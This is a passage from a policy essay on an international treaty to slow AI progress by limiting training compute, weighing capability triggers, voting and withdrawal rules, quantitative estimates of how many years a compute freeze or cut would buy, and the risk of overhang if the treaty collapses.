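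The treaty could borrow a rule from SALT II and rate each model by the best result anyone has got from it. One successful demonstration by an outside researcher would count against every copy of the model, just as SALT II counted every missile of a type as carrying MIRVs once one had been tested with them. Developers would then gain little by giving official testers a weak version. Because a single mistaken or fraudulent result could stop work in several countries, someone would have to repeat the demonstration before the cut took effect.

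Rules about scores don't help with models that nobody outside the developer has seen. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open and closed models, for example, had to leave them out. A company that expects a high score to bring a tenfold cut has a reason to delay testing and keep its best model for internal use. A treaty would therefore have to require testing to begin during training, whether or not the developer planned a release. Inspectors would need to know about every large run, so the treaty would still need the chip monitoring that a capability trigger might have seemed to replace.

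A trigger thus works better for revising an input limit than for replacing it. The FLOP limit stops the largest training runs before they start, and the tests can show that the limit is too high. But a low score on the tests should not be enough to raise the limit, since the testers may simply have missed something.

### Who can block a change?

A technical body can measure how much compute a capability needs, but it can't decide how much risk governments should accept. Daley makes this point about the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections, in which both sides' numbers were political judgments that did not come from seismologists.

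The body would also need to know what the limit was for. MIRI distinguishes between preventing superintelligence and preventing any model better than today's best. Someone worried about job losses might want the second goal, which calls for a lower limit and earlier cuts. If the treaty left the goal vague, technical reviews would turn into arguments about what the limit was for.

Opponents of an agreement can also exploit real uncertainty. Daley writes that opponents of the test ban seized on the possibility of muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise present each new training method as proof that the limit was useless. Daley recommends that the parties agree on threat models in advance, have independent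 teams repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty. The parties could begin before any treaty exists, with short cycles of joint or parallel exercises.

The voting rule determines who benefits from delay. If the United States and China must both approve every cut to the limit, either can keep an outdated limit in place by doing nothing, and the country that is ahead in algorithms will often want to. If a cut recommended by the technical body takes effect unless both object, neither can stop it alone. Raising the limit could still require both to agree. The limit would then be easier to lower than to raise, which favors caution, but a government that expects to lead will see this as a risk to its own industry.

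No voting rule can fully prevent a large country from blocking a change, because the country can withdraw from the treaty. SALT II allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. If a technical body ordered a cut that the United States or China found intolerable, that country might withdraw and the treaty could soon collapse. The body could reduce this risk by making frequent small cuts on a published schedule, so that neither country ever had to accept a hundredfold reduction at once.

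## How much time could a limit on inputs buy?

Better hardware and better methods both raise what a developer can train, so researchers often multiply them into one quantity. Effective compute is physical compute times the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. If physical compute grows by a factor p each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, a thousandfold rise in effective compute takes

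t = log(1000) / log(p × a)

years. With unchanged methods, a thousandfold rise would mean going from a training run of 10^24 FLOP to one of 10^27.

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that both rates stay constant, that everyone obeys the treaty from the first day, and that a shortage of chips does not slow the search for better methods. The fivefold growth it assumes without a treaty is at the top of Epoch AI's range of four to five times a year for the training compute of leading models.

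| Case | Physical compute per year | Algorithms per year | Years to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | × 5 | × 3 | 2.6 |
| Compute frozen | × 1 | × 3 | 6.3 |
| Compute frozen, and a tenth of the chips fail each year | × 0.9 | × 3 | 7 |
| The same, with research restrictions | × 0.9 | × 1.5 | 23 |
| No limit, faster algorithms | × 5 | × 6 | 2 |
| Compute frozen, faster algorithms | × 1 | × 6 | 3.9 |

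Freezing compute would delay AI progress by about 3.7 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, 1.8 years if they improve sixfold, and about 11 months at Scher's median rate of 16-fold. A freeze stops only the growth that comes from hardware, which is a smaller share of the total when algorithms improve faster.

The 23-year case depends on limiting both chips and research. If research restrictions halved the algorithmic factor to 1.5 but chips kept growing fivefold a year, a thousandfold rise would take 3.4 years, less than a year longer than with no treaty. The 1.5 is an assumption, since nobody has tried such restrictions.

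A ban on chip production might buy less than 3.7 years, even at the threefold rate, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow even without a ban, as lead times lengthen. If physical compute would only have doubled each year, freezing it would buy 2.4 years. Second, a production ban wouldn't freeze the leading developers' compute. They could more than triple it by taking over chips that now do other work, which would use up about one year of the delay.

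### If better algorithms need more chips

In the table, algorithms keep improving at the old rate without any new chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume nearly the opposite. They forecast the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

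In their model, only computing for experiments improves algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. The time horizon depends on A multiplied by training compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

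They checked part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used the same methods at several sizes. Ten times more training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. At that rate, a thousand times more effective compute would make it 23 times longer, going from a working day to about a month of work. The gains leveled off somewhat in the largest models, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

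The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 percent reliability seven years later than they otherwise would. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them must come after the slowdown begins. If the leveling off is real, the delays get longer, and one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

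This is a forecast of slower growth. The proportional rule doesn't carry over to a freeze, because it would imply that progress stops as soon as compute stops growing. By the equation above, algorithms would keep improving with a fixed E, but more and more slowly.

More recent data also count against strict proportionality. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while sales of AI computing capacity grew more slowly than in 2023. Something other than chips must have sped up progress, and reasoning models are a likely candidate. A limit on chips would therefore probably slow progress less than Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, but more than the table implies. Forethought's estimate for fixed compute implies that algorithms would improve 1.9-fold a year under a freeze. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take about 11 years.

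### Taking chips away

A treaty could also cut the compute that developers already use. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates the effect with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. If a company had a tenth of the compute for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs, the last stretch of progress toward superintelligence would take about six times as long, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Compute is frozen in both the full-compute and reduced-compute scenarios, so this slowdown comes from the cut and would add to any slowdown from a production ban that only freezes compute.

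The post also explains why multiplying compute by efficiency gives poor answers for a sudden cut. A company that loses nine-tenths of its chips keeps the models it has already trained, so its effective compute does not fall tenfold. But a better algorithm doesn't improve training that finished last year, so multiplying all past compute by today's efficiency makes the company look too strong. The post instead values each FLOP at the efficiency of the day when the company spends it. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor r, the slowdown works out as

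N = r^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

with β again measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find. If they get harder very quickly, N approaches the full factor of ten. If they don't get harder at all, N is just r. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now, and the simulation relies on a poll of AI researchers for how much experiments matter.

The delay also depends on timing. A commenter on the post had modeled military strikes that destroyed 90 percent of the leading laboratory's compute and damaged the supply chain. In the model, early strikes delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but strikes shortly before its training would have finished delayed it by only six months.

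*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a peacetime version, with a hard cap on each company's total R&D compute and a progressive tax below the cap. The cap and tax would restrict experiments that a limit on single training runs doesn't cover. A limit on single runs would serve only as a backstop.

### What would change the answer most

Running models for longer works like a one-time gain. If that gain is tenfold, training has to supply only a further hundredfold rise, and the delay from a freeze drops from 3.7 years to 2.5. A sudden tenfold gain from a new training method would have the same effect. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, big jumps that need far less compute than leading developers use have been rare, and a treaty gives no reason to expect more of them.

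The threat from cheating depends on how much compute stays hidden. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI Futures Model, thinks inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the nonprofit's median estimate of what a competent secret Chinese project could divert, about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, that would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or between a thirtieth and a twentieth of what OpenAI was using. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the secret project would need about three years to make up the difference.

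Automated research could change the answer more than any of these, because it would raise the growth rate itself. If AI systems found in four months what human researchers now find in a year, algorithms would improve 27-fold a year. A thousandfold rise with frozen compute would then take 2.1 years, less than the 2.6 years in the table's first row. Without the freeze it would take 1.4 years, so the freeze would delay it by only about eight months.

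The forecasts differ mainly on whether this can happen without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume it does not, and say their results hold only until such a loop begins. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, there is a good chance that a lack of compute would not slow the loop until its late stages. In the AI Futures Model, research depends heavily on compute for experiments even after AI systems take it over, which is why a tenfold cut still has such a large effect.

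### What a few years are worth

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a slowdown would give governments time to respond to new dangers before they became emergencies, and that companies could use computing power to make models harder to misuse. The United States and China could also use the time to develop better ways of checking each other, so a first agreement with crude inspections might lead to a stronger one. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says that controlling AI now requires time more than chips, energy or money.

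*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of that AI Futures Project proposal, puts less weight on the number of years. Five years in which researchers study advanced models, with help from those models, could reduce the danger more than ten years with only weak ones. Safety research done before the transformer, for example, might have been largely useless for today's models. It puts the chance of a very good future at 20 percent with no slowdown, 50 percent with ten years of blunt compute caps and 95 percent with ten years of a well-run Plan A. These are one person's guesses about a plan they helped write, but even in these guesses, blunt caps more than double the chance compared with no slowdown.

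The treaty also has to last. The same post cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. If that risk stayed constant over time, a treaty would have about a 65 percent chance of surviving the 6.3 years in the table's second row and about a 20 percent chance of surviving the 23 years in the fourth.

### Capability in storage

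If a treaty collapses, developers may quickly do everything it had prevented. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training causes a later jump only if it ends suddenly and developers can then catch up to where they would have been. If progress resumes at its old rate, a five-year pause still leaves AI five years behind. The paper expects an outcome between these two, because developers learn from each larger run how to do the next one and need revenue from new models to pay for it.

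How much AI progress could catch up after a treaty failed depends on which input the treaty limited. If it limited only training runs, chips would keep accumulating. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock would be nearly a hundred times larger after five years, and all of it could be used as soon as the treaty failed. A ban on chip production would prevent this buildup, and new factories would take years to build. MIRI's draft treaty could allow chips to accumulate because it lets factories keep running, although its council could cap their output.

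Plan A would deliberately build up a great deal of unused capability. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would pause most software progress around 2030 but let computing power grow, because the plan's backers think large models with readable reasoning are safer than small, highly efficient ones. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the deal collapsed. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, as the AI Futures Project estimates, one that would have taken a year would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033, or about a day after one in 2040. Companies would also have to publish their new algorithms, including any that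 regulators then banned as too dangerous, so a country that broke the deal could start using the banned ones at once.

Plan A proposes putting each country's new data centers where the other country could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would order their destruction, since it would lose its own data centers too and might not stop a rival that had already pulled ahead.

Forethought instead leans toward banning the construction of data centers and chip factories while allowing slow, controlled progress in software. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version of Plan A could limit mainly compute and says this would be easier to enforce. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects far more easily than chips do. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but prefers to start with the construction ban because it is easier to reverse. Governments could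 lift the ban and wait for new data centers to be built, but to undo a build-out they would have to destroy working ones.
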